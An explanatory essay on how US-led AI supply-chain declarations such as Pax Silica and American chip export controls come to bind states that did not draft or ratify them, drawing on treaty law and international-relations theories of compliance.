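# How AI Governance Agreements Written by a Few Exporting States Bind Countries That Did Not Write Them

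## The AI supply chain, the agreements and the rule of consent

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs specialised chips, the machines that make them, large data centres and models that only a few companies know how to train. A handful of states host the firms that supply these things. Since December 2025 the United States and a growing group of partners have issued declarations about protecting that supply and sharing it among themselves. Most governments had no part in writing them, which raises the question of how an agreement among a few exporting states can change the laws and conduct of countries whose parliaments never voted on it.

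An international declaration states shared aims but creates no legal duty, while a national rule, such as an American limit on chip exports, is legally binding and often applies to firms abroad. A country that tightens its own export law some months after signing a declaration may be responding to the declaration, to the American rule or to neither, and it is important to establish which.

### Who supplies what AI needs

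Developers train and run AI models using processing power, which the industry calls compute. Compute comes from a long supply chain, and several of its stages are chokepoints, where so few suppliers operate that they can cut a buyer off.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that train AI models but has no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for it, along with nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells them. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips, sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Most users rent the finished hardware from cloud companies or pay to use a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) that already runs on it.

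The table gives mid-2025 shares from the market trackers TrendForce (fabrication), Counterpoint Research (memory) and Synergy Research Group (cloud). Shares move from quarter to quarter, but the list of firms changes more slowly.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home state | Approximate share, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, then AMD; Google and Amazon for their own data centres | United States | Nvidia above 80% on most estimates |
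| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC 70% of contract chipmaking revenue |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Sole commercial supplier |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | South Korea, United States | 62%, 21% and 17% |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 30%, 20% and 13% |
| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | United States | No agreed measure |

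Lithography is the tightest chokepoint, since a buyer whom ASML turns away has no other supplier. Frontier models are probably the loosest, because Chinese developers publish the weights (the trained parameters) of models that trail the American leaders by some months, and anyone with the hardware can run them.

A state can also host a chokepoint without controlling it. ASML earns only about 1% of its revenue in Europe and sends its EUV machines almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). The same report describes the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict what ASML may sell to Chinese customers and which of their machines it may service. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the bill, but Congress may still set the terms of sale for the tightest chokepoint, which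 the Netherlands hosts. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, attributes Europe's weak bargaining position partly to its lack of a cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors.

### The rule of consent

In international law, a state ordinarily owes only what it has agreed to owe. The standard statement of this rule is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend the provision to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Article 36 presumes assent to rights until the third state indicates otherwise, so a state that stays silent can gain rights under a treaty it has not joined, but not obligations.

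The principle predates the convention. France argued that a clause in the Treaty of Versailles had abolished the customs-free zones that Switzerland enjoyed along the French border near Geneva. In 1932, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the clause did not bind Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, except to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it.

Under one large exception to the rule of consent, a treaty rule can become custom and bind all states if states generally follow it out of a sense of legal duty. Declarations less than a year old are far from meeting those conditions.

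The rule of consent also gives limited protection against pressure. Article 52 voids a treaty that a state concluded under the threat or use of force, but not one it concluded under economic pressure. Developing states tried to add economic pressure to the article when governments negotiated the convention, but they obtained only a separate declaration that condemned it without legal effect. A country that signs an agreement because it fears losing its chip supply has therefore legally consented.

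States consent to most important treaties in two steps. A minister or ambassador signs, and the state later ratifies, formally agreeing to be bound, usually after its legislature has approved. Between the two steps, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires only that the signatory refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification therefore adds time and a vote that can fail. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. In the United Kingdom, the government must lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which either House can object. American diplomats helped write the Vienna Convention and signed it in 1970, but the Senate never consented, so the United States is still not a party. The State Department nevertheless accepts much of the convention as customary law.

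Drafting a text is different from being legally bound by it, though people often confuse the two. A drafting state is one that took part in writing the text, and a non-drafting state is one that did not, whether or not it signed afterwards. The United States helped draft the Vienna Convention but is not a party to it, and many states have ratified treaties they did not help write.

A declaration that its signatories mean only as a political statement needs no ratification, because it is not a treaty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law". Whether a text meets that definition depends on its wording and circumstances, not on its title or whether only a minister signed it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled on whether the minutes of a meeting, which the foreign ministers of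 Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed, were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one, but the court held Bahrain to the minutes because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. Diplomats who want to avoid obligation therefore choose their verbs carefully.

### The three texts

The State Department launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a US-led group on AI supply chains, on 12 December 2025, together with the *Pax Silica Declaration*. The declaration fills less than two pages in the Lithuanian government's copy. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend". The word "shall", which treaties usually use to impose duties, does not appear. The signatories use "will" about their own future conduct only once, when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners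 to the full stack" of AI technology. This is only a promise to try, and no one has defined "trusted partners". The sentence still matters to outsiders because it treats access to AI technology as dependent on trust, without settling who decides which countries are trusted or how a country loses that trust.

On enforcement, the signatories say only that they "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure. "Respective" means that each government keeps its own rules, and the declaration adds no common one.

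The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* followed in June 2026, at the group's second summit in Washington. In the full text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "support" policies that promote innovation, "aim to champion" a pro-growth regulatory environment, "plan to deepen" cooperation and "endeavor to facilitate" cross-border investment. They use "will" only with "explore", when they say they will explore opportunities to export their AI technology jointly to partner countries.

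Of the three texts, the Joint Statement comes closest to domestic legislation, because it expresses a preference about how every signatory should regulate AI at home. A signatory that passed a strict AI law the week after signing would have departed from the spirit of the statement without breaking any promise in it. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) therefore overstates the commitment by reporting that the statement commits signatories to pro-innovation regulation.

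The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity dates from 15 November 2026. Its text and the State Department's announcement appear in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). In form it looks much more like a treaty than the other two. Like a treaty's preamble, it has a series of clauses beginning with words such as "Recognizing", "Affirming", "Convinced" and "Resolved". In a treaty these would lead to an agreement and numbered articles, but here they lead to the participants declaring "our common understanding" that two kinds of thing need protection.

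The declaration defines two categories. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. Critical infrastructure includes ports, logistics networks, energy and communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Both definitions are very broad. The participants attached no list of items, set no technical threshold and did not say who counts as hostile, so a customs officer could not tell from the declaration whether to stop a given shipment. American export rules, by contrast, set numerical limits on chip performance.

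The signatories then affirm that safeguarding these things is "a shared endeavor". VOA (2026) reported that they said they would work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies, but the declaration contains no such commitment. The firmer language comes from the State Department's announcement, which refers to "committing to protect it together". Most news reports also mention five working groups, on policy frameworks, adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs and security, but the declaration records only a resolve to set up working groups, and the announcement describes the five as proposed. At the signing, participants were still discussing what the groups might deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). If Pax Silica ever produces common rules, they will probably start in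 these groups.

### Who wrote them and who signed

The evidence on who wrote the Joint Statement is circumstantial, but it suggests the United States did. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, convened the meetings. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) calls him the architect of the project and credits the United States with spearheading the statement. Middle East AI News reported that Helberg's office issued it on 25 June, before the summit. It seems unlikely that most of the 35 signatories had much part in writing it.

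The San Francisco text shows a small trace of bargaining. It uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains, President Trump signed an executive order renaming AI. A footnote adds that for some participants the phrase refers to "artificial intelligence". Somebody evidently objected to the American term and secured the footnote, but the term stayed in the main text.

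The United States is therefore a drafting state of all three texts. The six other founders of Pax Silica may have negotiated some of the December wording, though how much is unclear. States that signed the same declaration in 2026 accepted a finished text and are non-drafting states with respect to it. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates did not sign in December, but they were among the original signatories of the San Francisco Declaration and may have had some say in its wording.

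Published counts of the signatories vary between six and 26. Nearly all of the differences come from counting different things on different dates.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7: United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| Pax Silica Declaration | End of June 2026 | 24: 23 states and the EU |
| Pax Silica Declaration | August 2026 | 25, after Italy joined on 31 July |
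| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 countries and regions |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10: the founding seven with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |

The figure of seven comes from *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, a Washington think tank. It fits the account in KBS World's *Pax Silica*, in which eight countries joined the United States at the December summit and all but the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates signed, making seven signatories with the United States. Elcano's analysts reached nine by counting those two as members. VOA named only six, leaving out the United Kingdom. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven for the launch, which is probably the total from some weeks later.

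Helberg's June total of 22 came while countries were still signing. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* has the right total of 24 but includes Italy, which had then signed only the Joint Statement, as Decode39's *Italy joins AI Opportunity declaration at Pax Silica Summit* makes clear. Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced the country's entry into Pax Silica itself on 31 July. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reaches 26 by adding Taiwan to 24 countries and the EU. Taiwan, home of the world's most important chip factories, backed the initiative in a separate statement but has not signed the declaration on chip supply.

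The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) lists Norway as the fifteenth signatory in May. Ten more signed in June, which should make 25 rather than 24, so one of the counts is wrong. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the San Francisco text within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds the European Commission to that list. Only the original ten signatories of that text are confirmed.

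### Signing without a vote

The EU's accession to Pax Silica is the clearest example of how the non-binding form affects parliaments. In March 2026 the member states' representatives did not let the Commission open talks, because France would have voted against it (Agence Europe, *Semiconductors*). France and others wanted to know how the initiative fitted with the G7 and what role the member states would keep, and some feared that Washington might try to divide them. After the Commission gave assurances, the representatives approved the move on 3 June without discussion, and the Commission signed the declaration later that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

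The European Parliament never voted on Pax Silica, and the EU treaties did not require it to. Marco Perugini explains why in *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires Parliament's consent to agreements with other countries on subjects where Parliament legislates within the EU. Semiconductor policy is such a subject, since Parliament co-decided the European Chips Act. But Article 218 does not cover non-binding instruments, and the Council had classified Pax Silica as non-binding. Perugini accepts that the procedure was formally correct but objects that the classification alone kept Parliament out.

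The objection has force, but the non-binding form that spared the EU a vote also had a disadvantage. The Commission went in on the understanding that an EU-US joint statement from August 2025 guaranteed European access to advanced chips, and it intended to ask Washington to confirm that access "without any export restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Pax Silica Declaration could not make that access an enforceable promise, as a treaty could have.

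National parliaments seem to have had little more involvement in Pax Silica. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, an opinion piece hostile to the initiative, found a single reference to it in the British Parliament by the end of May, a written question from the Labour MP Liam Byrne. The Foreign Office replied that the United Kingdom had signed and made no financial contribution.

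### When a rule is effectively binding

None of the three texts provides for a court, panel, inspections or penalties to enforce it. States that never signed have even fewer obligations under the texts than signatories do. The Commission told the member states that the declaration is "not legally binding" and does not change the EU's own export controls. Any binding effect on countries that did not sign must therefore come from national rules, above all the American export rules that determine who may buy advanced chips.

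Perugini sees membership itself as a further source of pressure. Contributions to a proposed $250 million Pax Silica Fund would create expectations that are awkward to disappoint, American-designed training programmes would spread American standards, and states outside the group might look like less reliable partners when chips are scarce. None of this would need a treaty. The forecast is reasonable, but there is little evidence of it so far. The State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate the money, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Bean, who supports the initiative, concedes that it has produced few tangible outcomes. Very little money has moved, so a member that left today would give up little of it.

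A rule is effectively binding on a state when the state owes no legal duty to follow it but follows it because refusing costs more. To show that this has happened, one needs evidence of three things:

1. The outsider changed its law or its conduct to match the rule.
2. It would not have done so otherwise.
3. It acted in order to keep access to something that the drafting states control.

A state counts as bound only if its law or conduct changes, so a minister's praise for partnership is not enough. The hardest condition to establish is that the state would not have made the change without outside pressure, because governments often want a rule for their own reasons and find it convenient to cite Washington. Useful evidence includes a draft law that the government had shelved and then revived under pressure, or the behaviour of a similar country with less to lose. Motive also matters, because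 a state that copies another out of admiration or to win a new benefit is not bound. The test can miss governments that adapt before anyone asks them to, since they may leave no evidence of the pressure they expected.

On the present evidence, joining Pax Silica does not pass this test. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, justified signing by saying it would open opportunities for the Dutch economy, strengthen the country's trading position and bolster economic security. These are mostly hopes of gain, at least as he presented them. The EU comes closer to passing, because the Commission openly tied its participation to the supply of chips. But the EU changed no law when it signed, and it expressly reserved the export controls that a drafting state would most want it to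 change.

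## Why a state follows rules it never accepted

Refusing a rule can leave a state worse off than following it, because a group of states goes ahead without it, because a supplier stops selling to it, or because its firms already follow the rules of a larger market. A different theory explains each of these reasons, and the theories lead to different expectations about a country that buys all its AI chips abroad.

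### Go-it-alone power

Lloyd Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, argued that a government can rationally join an agreement that it expects will leave it worse off than before, if other governments can go ahead without it. He called those governments' ability to proceed without it go-it-alone power. Gruber was objecting to the view, held by many theorists of international cooperation and above all by the political scientist Robert Keohane, that states join agreements because every member gains. He held that voluntary membership does not prove mutual gain.

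Suppose a country scores its position before any agreement at 10. A group of other states then makes an agreement. The country would now score 7 inside the group and 4 outside, perhaps because investment goes to members first. It would rather go back to 10, but the group's action has removed that option, so it joins. Joining leaves it 3 points better off than staying out, which is the only comparison a minister defending the decision at home would naturally mention, but 3 points worse off than before the group acted.

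The outcome also depends on what the group would gain. Suppose its members start at 10 too, reach 12 by acting alone and reach 13 if the country joins. Since 12 is better than 10, they will go ahead whatever the country decides and don't need to threaten it. If acting alone gave them only 9, the country could refuse and expect them to drop the plan, or hold out for better terms. Unhappy members stay for the same reason. According to the publisher's summary of Gruber's *Ruling the World*, many of the beneficiaries would go on benefiting even if the losers left.

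In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2004) considers who shapes an institution's design, giving most weight to states that can remove the old status quo as an option and to those that would be least unhappy without an agreement. The United States is in both positions on AI chips. It can change the terms of sale by regulation, and it can do without an agreement far more easily than a country that makes no chips.

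Gruber's main case is the European Monetary System (EMS), which from 1979 tied together the exchange rates of most European Community members. France and Germany could have created it by themselves. Gruber (1999) argues in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only for that reason, although they preferred the earlier floating rates.

The British half of this case looks weak. Britain joined the European Monetary System in 1979 but kept the pound out of its exchange rate mechanism, which limited currency movements, until October 1990, and left the mechanism in September 1992. For eleven years British governments evidently preferred to avoid the part with real obligations. Italy fits better because it entered the mechanism at the start, but it obtained a 6% margin for the lira when most members accepted 2.25%, so a reluctant joiner may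 still win concessions.

Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, makes a similar argument about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. He says the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the agreement but joined it anyway, though nobody bullied them. This is plausible for Canada. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, attributes Canada's reluctance partly to politicians expecting neither large economic benefits nor more political influence from a three-way deal. But Canada already had a trade agreement with the United States, and a separate US-Mexico deal would have eroded its advantage.

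Mexico is a much harder case for Gruber because its government joined willingly. In Cameron's account, the Mexican government sought economic gains, and it was Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, who proposed a trade agreement to Washington in 1990. According to *The Political Economy of Mexico's Entry to NAFTA*, the agreement mattered mainly as a commitment device that would force later governments to continue Mexico's own market reforms.

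The simple payoffs also leave out competition among the outsiders. Kevin Gallagher, who studies Latin American trade policy at Boston University, asked why governments in the region signed treaties with the United States that may not have been in their interest. Part of his answer is a "race" to reach the American market before competitors did. The payoff for staying out falls as others join. A country that scores 8 outside a small group and 7 inside it will stay out, but once its competitors have signed, the 8 may drop to 4. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in under eight months. A race would produce that pattern, but so would enthusiasm for the agreement.

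### Rosecrance's objections

Richard Rosecrance (2001) reviewed Gruber's book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* and welcomed its insight into why states join. He disagreed with Gruber on two larger matters, the decline of balancing (weaker states combining against a stronger one) and the reasons international institutions had grown in number and strength.

The score of 4 assumes that a country outside the group stands alone. If the states left out balance against the group by forming their own or finding another supplier, and this raises their score to 8, they will refuse the 7 and the first group will lose its power over them. Outsiders sometimes find such alternatives. After NAFTA put Japanese and European firms at a disadvantage in Mexico, Japan and the EU each negotiated a trade agreement with Mexico.

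Exclusion can also hurt the group. Castle argues in *The politics of non-membership* that countries may see a trade agreement that leaves them out as a threat, which harms political cooperation between members and non-members. His statistical analysis of nearly all preferential trade agreements and of countries' voting in the United Nations General Assembly supports this. In the example, any such loss would reduce the group's 12, and if the result fell below 10, the group would be better off not acting alone. For AI chips, the obvious alternative supplier is China. The more and better chips Huawei and other Chinese firms can export, the less go-it-alone power the United States has.

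The best evidence on how institutions grow comes from *The Forces of Attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2019), which compares trade ties and geopolitical alignment as explanations for the membership of 157 states in 252 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. Geopolitical alignment, measured by alliances and by how similarly states voted at the United Nations, accounted for about half of the membership decisions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for instance, admitted Turkey in 1961 because existing members wanted to support a NATO ally, although Turkey could contribute little to economic coordination. Japan, a committed aid donor in Asia, stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank because China had started it.

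This partly supports Rosecrance's doubts, since friendship and rivalry explain many decisions that Gruber might attribute to fear of exclusion. But Davis and Pratt did not test go-it-alone power as a separate explanation, and some states may have joined with their allies because they feared being the only one outside. Gruber probably overstates how well his mechanism explains institutions in general. His narrower point, that a state may join freely and still lose, holds despite the objections, and it is the part that matters for agreements on AI.

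### Weaponized interdependence

A country can also come under pressure without being asked to join anything. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in the United States. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, replied that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The sanctions still mattered to European firms, largely because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States.

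Farrell and Newman (2019) used this episode to introduce the term weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

The theory starts with how networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because a service with many users is worth more to each of them and central firms learn faster. Over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Private firms build these hubs for profit, mostly in the United States and other rich economies, and governments later find a use for them. Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected dependence to be largely mutual and any imbalance to shrink as other hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman argue that in the short to medium term the imbalance reinforces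 itself, since a challenger must persuade many users to switch at the same time.

A state with legal authority over a hub can use it for surveillance. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch all the inmates. The standard example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, from which the US Treasury obtained data on international transfers after the attacks of September 2001. Before the First World War, Britain similarly learned about the movement of strategic goods because so much of the world's trade, finance and insurance passed through London.

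The state can also deny others use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected some Iranian banks after the EU prohibited it from serving them.

To monitor other states or exclude them from a network, a state needs both authority over the network's hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies have both, so they can monitor and exclude other states as long as they agree among themselves. Over the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut other states out. This difference suggests that network power is distinct from the size of the American market or military.

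AI chips resemble finance more closely than the internet. American export law already allows Washington to deny access to chips, though several of the hub firms (ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix) are in allied or friendly states whose governments may disagree with it. Surveillance is less straightforward, because a bank sends messages through SWIFT every day, whereas a chip no longer passes through any hub once it is delivered. An exporter learns about the buyer mainly at the time of sale, from licence applications and customer checks. A cloud company knows who its customers are for as long as they rent and can end their access at once. A country that rents its compute from American firms is therefore more exposed to both surveillance and denial than one that owns its chips.

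Farrell and Newman also exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, because these are unlikely to give anyone this kind of power. AI models with public weights come fairly close to that description, although running them still takes chips.

### The Brussels effect

Rules can also spread through firms, without one government threatening another. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 because the European Union offers so many examples. The EU regulates its own market, foreign firms adapt to sell there, and some then apply the European rule everywhere because one version costs less than several.

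For example, the EU required new phones sold in its territory to use the USB-C port from the end of 2024. Apple, which had resisted the rule, moved the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023, including in countries with no charger law.

Bradford sets out five conditions under which a market's rules spread abroad in practice without any change in foreign law. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and those rules must be strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away to escape them, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, firms must find it impractical or too expensive to keep separate versions for different markets. Foreign law sometimes changes later, because firms that have already paid to meet the strict standard want their domestic competitors to face the same cost.

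The last condition fails for AI chips. Nvidia has designed chips for China that stayed under the American performance limits of the time, while selling more powerful ones elsewhere. The American limits also apply only to foreign buyers, so they create no domestic product standard that firms could extend to the rest of the world. The effect is more likely in how data centres are run. A company with sites in a dozen countries may well prefer a single system of security and customer checks that meets the strictest rule it faces.

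### What the theories predict for a chip importer

A country that buys all its AI chips abroad may follow exporters' rules it had no part in writing. The theories of why it does so differ over who acts first and what would relieve the pressure to comply.

| Theory | What should happen | When the pressure should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Go-it-alone power | The government joins the exporters' group, probably after its competitors have, although it would have preferred that no group existed | The group needs the importer in order to gain, or the states left out can form a rival group |
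| Weaponized interdependence | The government changes the specific law or conduct that the exporter objects to, whether or not it is a member, and then looks for other suppliers | Good suppliers exist outside the exporter's reach, or the states that host the hubs disagree |
| Brussels effect | Local firms adopt the foreign rule first, and legislation follows later or not at all | Firms can cheaply run different versions for different markets |

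Timing is the easiest way to tell these mechanisms apart. A law that a government rushes through after an exporter has held up a shipment looks like weaponized interdependence. A law that copies what the country's cloud companies have been doing for two years looks like the Brussels effect. Signing a declaration and then changing nothing fits go-it-alone power at most. In that case, joining probably harmed the country very little, so the example's drop from 10 to 7 would overstate its loss.

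The Brussels effect also fits poorly with the idea of a rule that effectively binds a state, because it is firms that are protecting their access to a market. People in the importing country may live under a foreign rule that their government has made no decision about.

### A compliance condition

A short formula can compare the cost of obeying with the cost of refusing. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the theorists above. A state complies when

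c < p × s × v × t

Here c is the total cost of compliance, p is the chance that the group cuts the state off if it refuses, s is the share of the state's compute that comes from the group, v is the yearly value of all its compute, and t is the number of years it would need to replace what it lost. The right-hand side is the expected loss from refusing. In Gruber's terms, with the old status quo already gone, the country complied because compliance left it 3 points worse off (from 10 to 7), while refusal would have left it 6 points worse off (from 10 to 4).

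A hypothetical country uses compute worth $2 billion a year, gets 90% of it from the exporting states and would need three years to replace that supply. If it sees a 30% chance of being cut off for breaking a rule, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.9 × $2 billion × 3, or $1.62 billion. If it got only half its compute from those states and could replace it within a year, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 billion × 1, or $0.3 billion. A rule that costs $0.5 billion to follow is worth obeying in the first case but not in the second.

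The table adds the cases in between, with the chance of a cut-off at 30% throughout.

| Share from the group | Years to replace | Expected loss from refusing | Comply at a cost of $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | $1.62 billion | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | $0.90 billion | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | $0.54 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 1 | $0.30 billion | No |

With these numbers, refusal is worthwhile only if the country has both a second supplier and a faster way to replace lost compute. The heavily dependent country should comply even if it thinks a cut-off is fairly unlikely, because complying is the better choice once the probability exceeds about 9%. For the country with alternatives, that threshold is 50%.

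The chance of a cut-off, p, is the hardest term to estimate. It should measure how much compliance reduces the risk. If a country faces a 30% risk when it refuses and a 20% risk when it complies, p is 10%, and the first country's expected loss falls from $1.62 billion to $0.54 billion. An exporter therefore weakens its own leverage if it changes its rules often or will not promise supply to countries that cooperate. The EU had this problem with Pax Silica, since the declaration could not guarantee the access to chips that the Commission wanted.

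The formula also treats a cut-off as an immediate loss, which is roughly right for a country that rents its compute. But a country that owns its chips can keep running them after new sales stop. Its loss starts small and grows as the hardware ages, so the formula overstates the pressure on it.

### What the formula leaves out

Security ties can make a country more or less likely to comply. A country that relies on American troops may follow an American chip rule even when the burden outweighs the value of the compute, because its security is also at stake. An ally may also get easier terms. Davis and Pratt note that the United States supported South Korea's entry into the OECD despite Korean reservations about opening its financial sector, and helped Japan join the postwar trade regime without removing substantial trade barriers. This leniency lowers c. Friendship may also lower p if the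 ally doubts that Washington would ever cut it off.

The formula also treats a country as a single decision-maker, but the costs it compares usually fall on different people. A $0.5 billion cost that falls on a few manufacturers with large sales to China may matter more to ministers than a $1.62 billion risk spread across thousands of firms that use AI. Conversely, in the case where the expected loss is only $0.3 billion, a single national cloud company might bear nearly all of it and lobby hard enough to get the rule adopted.

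Finally, some governments want the rule for their own reasons, as Mexico apparently wanted NAFTA. A country worried about smugglers using its ports might tighten checks on chip shipments regardless of what Washington did. For such a country, c is zero or negative, so the condition holds even when the risk of a cut-off is very small.

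## Limits on chips, cloud computing and AI models

Whether a state loses its compute depends mostly on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern American exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and grants the licences sellers need before shipping a controlled item to certain buyers or countries.

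These regulations impose duties on companies, including foreign ones, but affect foreign governments indirectly. Suppose, for example, that a Chilean-owned company orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, already built into servers, for a data centre near Santiago. The company has no American owners, and Chile was not among the founders of Pax Silica.

### How American law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

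Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* defines the three kinds of movement that BIS regulates. An export leaves the United States for another country. A re-export goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer gives an item a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. Whether a movement needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A seller may therefore need a licence for every buyer in one country but not for most buyers in another.

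The Chilean order may never enter the United States. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, another firm builds it into a server there or in Mexico, and the server ships directly to Chile. American law still applies because of the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims jurisdiction over goods made entirely abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule covers goods that contain no American parts and never pass through the United States, as long as they were designed with American software or made with a machine of American design. TSMC uses both for its advanced chips, so the shipment from Taiwan to Chile is a re-export, and the Taiwanese shipper needs whatever licence an American exporter would need.

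The rule was decades old in 2020, when BIS extended it to chips that foreign factories made with American tools to designs by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and shipped its last chips to the company that September, although Huawei had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. Taiwan had passed no law against the sales. TSMC stopped them to keep its access to American tools, so the case meets the test for an effectively binding rule if that test is applied to a company instead of a state.

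In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and told sellers to presume that all chipmaking machines contain one. Mondaq concluded that the change affected virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. But BIS exempted shipments from some thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted controls of their own. Exempting countries with equivalent controls gives governments a direct reason to copy the American rule, because their firms then answer to their own authorities. The rule on AI chips has no such exemption and applies to every destination.

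### Restricted buyers and restricted uses

The seller must also check the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them controlled goods needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS this power and lets it act without first inviting public comment, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In September 2025 BIS applied the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this rule that November, during a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary can generally still buy if BIS has not listed it separately.

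The Chilean company is not on the list. That leaves end-use controls, which are licence requirements that depend on what the buyer will do with an item. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world for an entity headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that this covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If a Chinese parent owned the Chilean company, the company's supplier would have needed a licence long before the latest rule.

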